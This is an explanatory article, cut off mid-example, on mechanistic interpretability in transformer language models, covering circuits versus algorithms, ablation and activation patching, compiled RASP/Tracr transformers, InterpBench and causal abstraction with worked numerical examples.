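# Circuits in transformer language models: the parts that produce a behaviour and the algorithm they carry out

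## What a circuit is and how it differs from an algorithm

A language model such as GPT-2 takes in text and predicts what comes next, using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how a model uses these numbers to make its predictions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

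A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour, and an algorithm is the sequence of steps those parts carry out. Papers tend to use "circuit" for both, because researchers usually look for them together. But the evidence for each is different, and researchers can know which parts matter while having very little idea what they compute.

### The parts of a transformer

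Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from repeated layers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. ("Reads" and "writes" are the field's usual words for this, and they mean only multiplying by a matrix and adding.)

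Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first, the attention head, moves information from one position to another. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies of their contents to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head working at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and add a vector that makes "Mary" a likelier next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, and a different pair of matrices governs each.

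A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that, roughly, heads route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or supply stored facts.

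After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often compare just two logits. In the sentence above, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is positive when the model gives the right answer the higher score.

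If h is the stream on entering a layer, and we leave out a rescaling step that the survey also leaves out, one layer does this:

h′ = h + (sum of the outputs of all heads reading h)

h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP block reading h′)

The final stream is the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks in every layer have added. The input to any late component is likewise a sum, with one term for each earlier component. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which every component is a node and an edge runs from each node to every later one that can read its output. The edges all point forward, so there are no loops.

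Such graphs are dense. GPT-2 small, which is often studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 9,504 pairs in which a head can read the output of a head in an earlier layer, not counting the MLP blocks. Most of these edges may carry little information. A head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads whose subspaces do not overlap hardly affect each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can estimate the strength of a connection from the weights alone, by multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix.

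### Cutting a circuit out of the graph

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave a testable definition of "circuit". M is the model's whole graph, M(x) is the logits it outputs on input x, and a circuit C is a subgraph of M. A subgraph can't run on its own because its nodes need input from nodes outside it. Wang and colleagues therefore run the full model with every node outside C switched off, and define C(x) as the resulting logits. The circuit is faithful if C(x) closely matches M(x) on the behaviour being studied. A behaviour is always defined by a stated set of inputs and a stated score, such as the logit difference between two names.

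Switching off a component, or ablating it, means replacing its output with something uninformative, and the choice of replacement can determine which components end up in the circuit. For example, a made-up model might have two components, A and B, whose outputs add up to the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit. The answer is Mary on half the prompts and John on the other half. A outputs 5 when the answer is Mary and 3 when it is John, while B always outputs −4.

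| What we do | Score when the answer is Mary | Score when the answer is John |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | −1 |
| Set A to zero | −4 | −4 |
| Set A to its mean, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Give A its value from the other prompt | −1 | +1 |
| Set B to zero | +5 | +3 |
| Set B to its mean, −4 | +1 | −1 |
| Give B its value from the other prompt | +1 | −1 |

Under zero ablation, the circuit includes both A and B, because the model answers John to every prompt without A and Mary to every prompt without B. Under mean ablation, the circuit is A alone, because fixing B at its average doesn't change the model's output. Both results are correct, since B supplies a constant that the sum needs but carries no information about which prompt the model was given.

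Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation for this sort of reason, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a built-in offset. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. But the result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. If we had averaged A over Mary prompts only, its mean would be 5, ablating it would leave the score on those prompts at +1, and A would seem to do nothing. The real experiment had the same problem, because every sentence in the test set repeats a name. An average over those sentences would still contain the fact that some name occurs twice, which is the information the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and did so within each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

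Resample ablation replaces the component's value with the one it had on another input, drawn at random, so the replacement is a value the component really produces. Mean ablation can use a value that the component never produces, as with A, which never writes its mean of 4 on any prompt. This does no harm in a plain sum, but when later parts of the network are nonlinear, an average can put the model in a state that no actual text would. The drawback of resampling is that it brings in information from the other prompt. Resampling A from a John prompt pushes the model towards John instead of leaving it undecided, so one has to average over many draws. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice among zero, mean and resample ablation may change the circuit that researchers recover for the same model and task.

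The same operation is called activation patching when the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. The experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt, storing every activation, and then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. A third run repeats one of these prompts with one component's value replaced by its value from the other run, and everything downstream is recomputed. Putting the altered value into the normal run tests whether the component is needed, and putting the normal value into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Component A in the table passes both tests because the score changes sign each time.

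Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate patching by storing a model's activations on "The capital of France is" and inserting one of them while the model processes "The capital of Germany is". If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the patched component carries information that the model uses to answer. Patching therefore gives some idea of what a component carries, whereas ablation shows only that the component matters. The method is also called interchange intervention, mostly by researchers who use it to test a proposed algorithm. Wang and colleagues developed a finer version, path patching, in which the swapped value travels only along chosen edges.

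### Which things count as nodes

The word "circuit" is older than this definition, and its meaning has varied somewhat. Chris Olah and colleagues introduced it to the field in *Zoom In* (2020), part of a project on networks that classify images. The nodes in their circuits are features, meaning directions in the space of neuron activations that respond to something identifiable in the input, such as a curve. They write that ["Features are connected by weights, forming circuits"](*Zoom In*).

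Elhage and colleagues applied the word "circuit" to transformers but gave it a different meaning. For a one-layer model with attention heads and no MLP blocks, they expanded the model's equations into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output logits. Each head yields two large matrices with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key circuit describes how strongly any token attends to any other, and the output-value circuit describes how attending to a token changes the logits. A circuit in this sense is a path through weight matrices, with the advantage that one can read it off without running the model on any prompt. To make this possible, they left out the MLP blocks, an omission they called a major weakness of the work.

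Wang and colleagues' circuit exists only relative to a set of prompts. Their definition allows almost anything in the model's computation as a node, including single neurons, but in practice their nodes are attention heads, each at a particular token position. In early trials, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first layer's, but could not do it at all when they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer. Their main experiments leave all the MLP blocks running, although they describe the circuit as a list of heads. Before comparing the sizes of published circuits, it helps to check which components were left running but not counted.

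In 2026, researchers define circuits more loosely and are more open about doing so. For Bayat Makou and colleagues, a circuit is a sparse subgraph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They intentionally make the definition depend on the method, so a different way of drawing the graph, choosing edges or scoring the result gives a different circuit. Barez and colleagues allow both components and features as nodes, so their definition also covers recent work that replaces heads and blocks with learned features. They also distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers test on a whole dataset, from circuits that trace the model's decision on one input.

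### Why a circuit has to be small

The conditions so far allow the whole model to count as a circuit. M is a subgraph of itself, and because there is nothing outside it to ablate, it matches M perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines a circuit as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, whose output variable equals the model's output on every input in the task. Any model trivially meets this definition too, as a graph with one node that contains the entire model. Adding a node that doesn't affect the output to a valid circuit also gives a valid circuit.

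A circuit claim must therefore require the circuit to be small. In the two-component model under mean ablation, A alone and A with B score equally well, and the only reason to choose A alone is that it has fewer parts. Sun and Toneva do not ask for the smallest circuit, because earlier work has shown that finding it is computationally intractable. Researchers instead use a search that removes what it can and stops at some threshold, or, as Wang and colleagues did, separately check that the circuit contains no irrelevant nodes. A larger circuit can usually match the model more closely, so a circuit's size and its score are each hard to interpret without the other.

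### One sum, two methods

After finding a small, faithful circuit, we still need to identify the algorithm it carries out. Arithmetic on an abacus illustrates the difference between a circuit and an algorithm.

Suppose the behaviour is to answer sums correctly, such as giving 85 for 47 + 38. One algorithm for this is column addition, which adds 7 and 8 to get 15, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8 tens. With pencil and paper, the carried 1 is a small digit above the tens column. On a school abacus with ten beads on each wire, one wire stands for units and the next for tens. Once ten beads have gone across on the units wire, the pupil pushes them back and carries the 1 by moving one extra bead on the tens wire. The pupil follows the same steps as on paper with different materials, so these are two realisations of one algorithm.

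Another pupil uses the same abacus but treats every bead on every wire as worth one. This pupil slides 47 beads across, then 38 more, and counts them all, also getting 85. This is a second algorithm in the same device. The two algorithms differ partly in their mapping, the rule for which physical state stands for which quantity. For example, a bead on the second wire stands for ten in column addition but for one here.

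The two pupils can't be told apart by their answers, but they can by interfering partway through the calculation. Erasing the carried digit on paper changes the result to 75, and so does pushing back the carried bead. In the counting method, pushing back any bead changes the result to 84. Formal tests of whether a network implements an algorithm are stricter versions of this. They change an intermediate value and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

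For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues propose a three-step algorithm: find the names that have occurred so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The steps are defined without reference to heads, while the circuit is a set of heads. The paper's central claim is that particular groups of heads carry out particular steps. A reader could accept the list of heads but doubt the steps, or find the steps plausible but think the list is incomplete.

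Researchers can start from either the circuit or the algorithm. In Sun and Toneva's description, bottom-up work isolates the circuit and then tries to explain what its parts do, which usually takes a lot of manual effort. Top-down work proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Its weak point is the proposal, because nobody may know what a plausible algorithm for a complex task looks like.

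### Marr's levels and multiple realisability

The distinction between a circuit and an algorithm follows an older one by the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes it uses to do this. The implementation level concerns how the system physically realises those processes. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) restates these levels for language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the implementation level with devices, from mechanical ones to the silicon in a phone, that can all implement the same algorithmic steps.

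Behaviour, algorithm and realisation match Marr's levels fairly well, with two adjustments. First, a description at Marr's top level includes more than a record of behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defines that level as what problem the system is solving and what the ideal solution would be. Second, the relevant realisation in a transformer is its weights and activations, and the chip it runs on hardly matters. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) allows for this by referring to a physical or software medium.

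Holtzman and Tan think that mechanistic interpretability works best at the implementation level, though it can reach the algorithmic one. Millière and Buckner say that it specifically targets the algorithmic level. The disagreement looks smaller given that a typical circuit paper describes both levels. Its list of heads with their ablation scores describes the implementation, and its sequence of steps describes the algorithm. An algorithm can be trivial, just as a circuit can. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* observes that, without some interpretation of the activations, one could only point to the network's entire computation and call that the algorithm. One could do the same for any network, so it wouldn't explain how a particular network works.

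Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical arrangements can realise the same function or state. Sun and Toneva built a clear example of something close to this, in which six algorithms produce the same behaviour and 100 transformers implement each algorithm. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten entries from ten possible values with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva coded each algorithm by hand as a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm by construction. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

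Whether two systems use the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the steps. Two pupils doing column addition may both reach the step "add 7 and 8", which one does by recalling the answer and the other by counting on fingers. They use the same algorithm if that counts as a single step, but different ones if the description includes how each pupil finds the sum. For this reason, Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm" and speak of an "interpretation" at a chosen level of abstraction.

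### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Mechanistic interpretability takes its name from mechanisms, which philosophers of science define as sets of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field ultimately seeks mechanisms in this sense. Millière and Buckner explain mechanistic interpretability in the same terms, using the simple example of a clock that can be opened to watch its parts move. The survey by Barez and colleagues similarly defines a mechanism as an organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour, and treats a circuit as one way to describe a mechanism.

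Others use "mechanism" to mean the computation. *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), traces the field's name to causal mechanisms, functions that turn some variables of a causal model into others. It notes that language processing researchers had earlier used "mechanisms" for a network's internal algorithmic implementation, with Marr in mind. Bayat Makou and colleagues need something like this second meaning for their title. They found circuits that differ in their edges but appear to compute the same thing, which they describe as many circuits with one mechanism. If a mechanism were a particular set of parts and connections, different circuits would be different mechanisms and the title would contradict itself.

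The philosophical sense of "mechanism" is flexible. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Mechanisms nest inside one another, as cells do in organs, and which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. Two different circuits may count as the same organised parts if both are described coarsely enough, say as "something that finds the repeated name" feeding "something that copies the other one". However, a description that coarse is already close to a description of an algorithm.

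From here on, "mechanism" means the computation that produces a behaviour, described at the level of the algorithm. "Circuit" means the subgraph, and "realisation" means the particular components, connections and weights that carry out an algorithm in a given model. Some researchers in the cases below use "mechanism" for the heads themselves, and this is noted where it occurs.

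## Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers studying a trained model have to infer its algorithm from its parts, with no correct answer to check against. They can avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first and then building a transformer that carries it out. They then know the algorithm, the circuit and the mapping between the two before running any experiments.

### A programming language for transformers

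*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. RASP programs work on sequences that have one value for each input token. A program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from 0.

A program can make new sequences in two ways. An elementwise operation, which corresponds to an MLP block, computes each position's new value from the values already at that position, for instance by checking whether the token there is "x". The other way moves information between positions, using two operations called select and aggregate. Select applies a yes-or-no rule, such as "the second comes no later than the first", to every pair of positions and records the answers in a grid called a selector, the other type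 of variable in RASP. For each position, aggregate then averages a sequence over the positions that the selector marks "yes". Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head, with the selector representing where the head attends and the sequence representing what it copies.

RASP also rules out steps that a transformer can't perform. For example, a program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could therefore tell from a program how many layers and heads would be enough to run it, but they didn't work out the weights.

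### From three lines of code to two working parts

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. It first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and lists every value each node could take. This list is finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited. The compiler then translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads. It places each block or head in a layer after those whose output it needs, and gives each sequence in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream. Finally, it fills in the weight matrices.

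Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", and leaving out the start-of-sequence marker that Tracr requires, the compiled model produces these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
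| Positions the head attends to | first | first 2 | first 3 | all 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first line of code becomes an MLP block, which writes a 1 into the dimension reserved for `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The other two lines become a single attention head. The second line makes the head attend equally to the current position and every earlier one. Tracr gets these equal weights by scoring the selected positions above the rest and multiplying all the scores by 100. The softmax, the standard formula that turns scores into attention weights, then divides nearly all the weight evenly among the selected positions. At "c" there are three selected positions, so each gets a weight very close to 1/3. The third line makes the head copy `is_x`, so at "c" the head computes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 and writes 1/3 into the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

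Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, beginning with attention, so the model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing. The circuit is therefore one MLP block and one head, and the mapping specifies which dimension of the residual stream represents each variable. We can test this mapping in the same way as the abacus. If we change `is_x` at "a" from 0 to 1 in the program, the output becomes 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. Overwriting the matching number in the residual stream, just after the MLP block writes it, should change the transformer's output to the same four values.

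### Six programs and 600 transformers

The 600 transformers that Sun and Toneva built to recognise permutations of the numbers 1 to 10 began as RASP programs of this kind. The four sorting programs differ in how they check the sorted list. For instance, one looks at the differences between neighbours and another at whether odd and even numbers alternate. One of the two counting programs replaces each number with how many numbers in the list are smaller, then looks for repeats. With three numbers instead of ten, these three programs go through the following steps:

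| Program | List 3, 1, 2 | List 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that the differences are equal | 1, 2, 3; differences 1, 1; yes | 1, 2, 2; differences 1, 0; no |
| Sort, then check that odd and even alternate | 1, 2, 3; yes | 1, 2, 2; no |
| Count the smaller numbers, then look for repeats | 2, 0, 1; no repeats, so yes | 0, 1, 1; a repeat, so no |

The answers agree but the intermediate values don't. (Taken literally, the first program would also accept ten copies of the same number, since the differences would all be 0, so the programs may not agree on every possible list.)

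Sun and Toneva trained 100 transformers for each program, using a method from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). The method matches each part of a compiled transformer to a part of a new one that starts with random weights. During training, it makes the same interchange interventions in both models and penalises the new model when their outputs differ. An older version of the method did only this, and Gupta and colleagues found that in the resulting models, parts with no assigned role still affected the output because training had never intervened on them. Their stricter version also patches the unassigned parts and penalises any resulting change in the output.

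Sun and Toneva's variants had between 2 and 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and a residual stream of anywhere from 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Because they knew which model used which algorithm, they could use the models to test Congruity, a score meant to show whether two models share an algorithm without anyone having to work out what the algorithm is. For two models A and B, it works like this:

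1. Generate two variants that share A's algorithm and two that share B's.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations. The distance between two variants is the error left over when a linear transformation tries to turn the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
3. Take one A variant. If it is at least as close to the other A variant as to a B variant, count 1, and otherwise 0.
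4. Do the same starting from a B variant, so that each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to a running total s.
5. After n rounds, Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B use the same algorithm, the A variants and B variants are effectively drawn from the same pool. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so a round adds 1 on average and Congruity is 1. If the algorithms differ and the difference shows up in the activations, the variant from the same family is always closer, so every round adds 2 and Congruity is 0.

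Models built from the same program scored high. Congruity averaged 0.01 between the sorting programs and the counting programs, which means the variant from the same family was closer about 99.5% of the time. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, which corresponds to about 79% of the time. That average seems to include each sorting program's score against itself. If it does, and if those scores were near 1, different sorting programs would average only about 0.24 against each other.

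An in-between score makes sense for programs that share their first step and differ in the second, because they are one algorithm when described coarsely as "sort, then check" and four when described more finely. For this reason, Sun and Toneva suggest treating Congruity as a matter of degree. However, all 100 variants of a program were made from one compiled transformer, so they may resemble each other more than independently trained models with the same algorithm would. Sun and Toneva also applied the score to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of ordinarily trained language models, where they had to make variants by patching heads outside the known circuit.

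### Answer keys for circuit-finding methods

Models with known circuits are also useful for testing methods that search for circuits automatically. The InterpBench collection contains 86 small transformers made with the stricter training method. 85 come from RASP programs, and the last carries out a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the sentence about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues gave the models more heads than the programs need, so that a search method has heads to exclude.

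They ran several methods on 16 of the models and compared the edges each method chose with the true ones. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can mask out. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found little difference between them. Plain edge attribution patching did badly, but a version that averages gradients taken at several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

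Knowing the true circuit also makes it possible to see what kinds of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used 16 InterpBench models to compare its method, CircuitLasso, with the two versions of edge attribution patching. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors, and the rest were wrongly included edges. Faithfulness scores alone would separate the two kinds of error less clearly, because missing an edge with a small effect may hardly lower the score, and including an extra edge may not lower it at all.

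It is less clear how far such results carry over to larger models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, describes the InterpBench tasks as relatively simple because people crafted the circuits by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) needed known circuits to both train and test a circuit finder, and found too few in InterpBench. Its authors knew of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so they added more synthetic models.

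Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on models this small won't succeed on the largest ones. This seems right for most failures, but not all. Their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every intervention in the validation set gave the right result. That could be why some gradient-based methods did badly, and if so, they might do better on an ordinary model. Lindner and colleagues similarly note that compiled models may lack features of real models that some methods rely on. They also warn that a method may pass only because compiled models are so easy to interpret, so they treat such tests as a "minimum bar".

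Even the known circuit depends somewhat on the choice of ablation. With mean ablation, only the parts in the known circuit affected the output of the InterpBench models, but with zero ablation some other parts did too. The strict training penalises an unassigned part only if patching it changes the output, so the part can still add a constant that the rest of the model needs, like component B in the earlier table. Gupta and colleagues accept that the known circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

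### How ordinary training differs

Unlike a trained transformer, a compiled one has mostly zero weights, and each sequence in the program has its own dimensions in the residual stream, which researchers can label and read directly. Trained models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. RASP's selection is yes-or-no, so it can't express attention patterns with graded weights. Its programs also can't raise or lower a word's probability the way circuits in language models do.

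The stricter training method makes the weights more realistic. For one task that Gupta and colleagues plotted, their model's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a transformer trained on the task in the ordinary way. ACDC's behaviour on ordinary transformers was also closer to its behaviour on models trained with the stricter method than to its behaviour on compiled ones. The algorithm may still be unrealistic, because the method forces the model to use the one in the program, and ordinary training might have produced another.

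Lindner and colleagues saw a model drift from its program after a much milder intervention. They compressed the residual stream of compiled models, training only the compression matrix. The program that counts "x" tokens still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth. In the terms used here, the mapping changed but the algorithm may well have survived, since the model still appears to work out a target position for each number and move the number there.

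Ordinary training can also produce a different algorithm from the program's. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on tasks for which they had written RASP programs. For counting how often each token occurs, with a start marker, the trained head attended to much the same positions as the program's selector. For sorting, their program needed two layers, but transformers with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, or 99.9% with an extra head and a wider residual stream. The attention in these models was fairly uniform. Weiss and colleagues think the models had learned to count how many times each token appeared in the whole input, then use those counts to compute separately at each position which token belongs there. This works because the number of possible tokens is limited. When they also trained two-layer models to match the program's attention patterns, the models learned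 those patterns and scored above 99%, so training could produce the program's algorithm too.

More recently, researchers have tried to recover the program from the trained weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) applied an automatic procedure to small GPT-2-style models trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. When a model also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the procedure often recovered a short, readable program. So at least some transformers learn RASP-like algorithms without having them imposed, though the evidence so far comes from small models and formal problems.

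## When a network implements an algorithm: the same-or-different task

A compiled transformer carries out its program because someone built it to do so. For a network that learned its task from examples, the claim that it implements a particular algorithm is a hypothesis, and testing it requires a definition of "implements". Much current work takes this definition from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more complicated system.

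*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for A A and B B, because both pairs match, and for A B and C D, because neither does. It is no for A B and C C, because only one pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers had argued that the task needs a system that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would fail on new objects. But networks handled new objects well, so researchers wanted to know whether the networks had learned the symbolic algorithm or something else.

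### Three equality gates and a small network

The natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Each comparison is an equality gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. If every object is a 0 or a 1, and A1 to A4 stand for the four objects, the algorithm is:

```
B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
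C  = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

C is the answer, with 1 for yes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network that does the task with ordinary units instead of gates. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Written out unit by unit, with h for the first hidden layer and k for the second, the network is:

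```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)        h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)        h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)        k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

The network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is above 0. These are its values for one example of each case:

| Input | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
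|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0, 1 1 (both pairs match) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 0, 1 1 (only the second matches) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 0, 0 1 (only the first matches) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 0, 0 1 (neither matches) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the gap between the first two inputs, and h3 + h4 is the size of the gap between the other two. The second layer computes the difference between these gaps, k1 + k2, and their total, k3 + k4. If only one pair differs, the difference and the total are both 1, so subtracting 0.99 times the total leaves 0.01. With a weight of exactly 1, y would be 0 for every input and the answer would always be yes. With +0.99 instead of -0.99, the last row would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.

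### The mapping and the commuting condition

A network that had memorised all 16 possible inputs would also get the right answers, so to claim that this network implements the gates, we need a mapping from its activations to the algorithm's variables. The inputs stand for A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal and 0 if they aren't, and h3 and h4 give B2 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't stand for anything in the algorithm.

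*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that every mapping of this kind can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. This mapping uses all three. It ignores k1 to k4, merges h1 and h2 into B1, and treats the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "differ".

The mapping also has to hold when we intervene on the network. Take the input 1 0, 1 1, for which y is 0.01 and the answer is no. If we set h1 and h2 to 0, their values when the first pair matches, y falls to 0 and the answer becomes yes. Under the mapping, this intervention corresponds to setting B1 to 1 in the algorithm. B2 is already 1, so C becomes 1 and the answer is again yes.

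Causal abstraction requires these two routes to agree for every intervention that the mapping covers. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network, τ for the translation of the network's state and ω for the translation of the intervention. The condition is then:

τ(result of running N under i) = result of running A under ω(i)

This is called the commuting condition because intervening and translating give the same result in either order. Pushing back the carried bead on the abacus was an informal test of the same kind.

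The condition has to hold only for interventions that the mapping covers, and this restriction is important. Suppose we set h1 and h2 both to 5. A mapping that covered this case would give B1 the value 1, because the two are equal. But the network uses their sum, which is now 10, and treats the first pair as very different. If the second pair matches, y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the network answers no while the algorithm answers yes. The mapping doesn't need to cover this combination, because no input makes both units positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict the condition to interventions with values that the network can produce on real inputs, mostly interchange interventions.

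### Interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing

Trained networks rarely meet the commuting condition exactly. Sun and Toneva object that an all-or-nothing condition makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. Researchers therefore usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Each test runs both on a "base" input but replaces a value in the algorithm, and the corresponding value in the network, with the one from a "source" input.

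The gate network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to swap B1, and the network and algorithm agree on all of them. They also agree on all 4,096 combinations when B1 and B2 take their values from two different sources. A score needs to be compared with chance, because a random source has the same value of B1 as the base half the time, which leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged. Two units with no influence on the output would therefore still score 50%. The score also depends on which interventions go into the average, and *Causal Abstraction* makes this choice explicit by including a probability distribution over interventions in its formal definition of approximate abstraction.

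In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed another test, causal scrubbing. An interchange intervention typically changes a variable and checks for the predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. In the gate network, if the first pair differs, we can replace h1 and h2 with their values from any other input whose first pair differs, such as (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the answer should stay the same. Parts of the network with no role in the hypothesis get values from randomly chosen inputs. The experimenter makes all these replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis identified the wrong units, the units that actually compute the answer would receive random values, and performance would drop. *Causal Abstraction* treats causal scrubbing and interchange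 interventions as special cases of one theory.

### Why trained networks needed a rotation

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own pair of units. Training seldom produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two hidden units and a simpler task, answering yes only if both inputs are 1. To two decimal places, it works like this:

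```
u1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
u2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
answer yes if u1 + u2 is above 1.8
```

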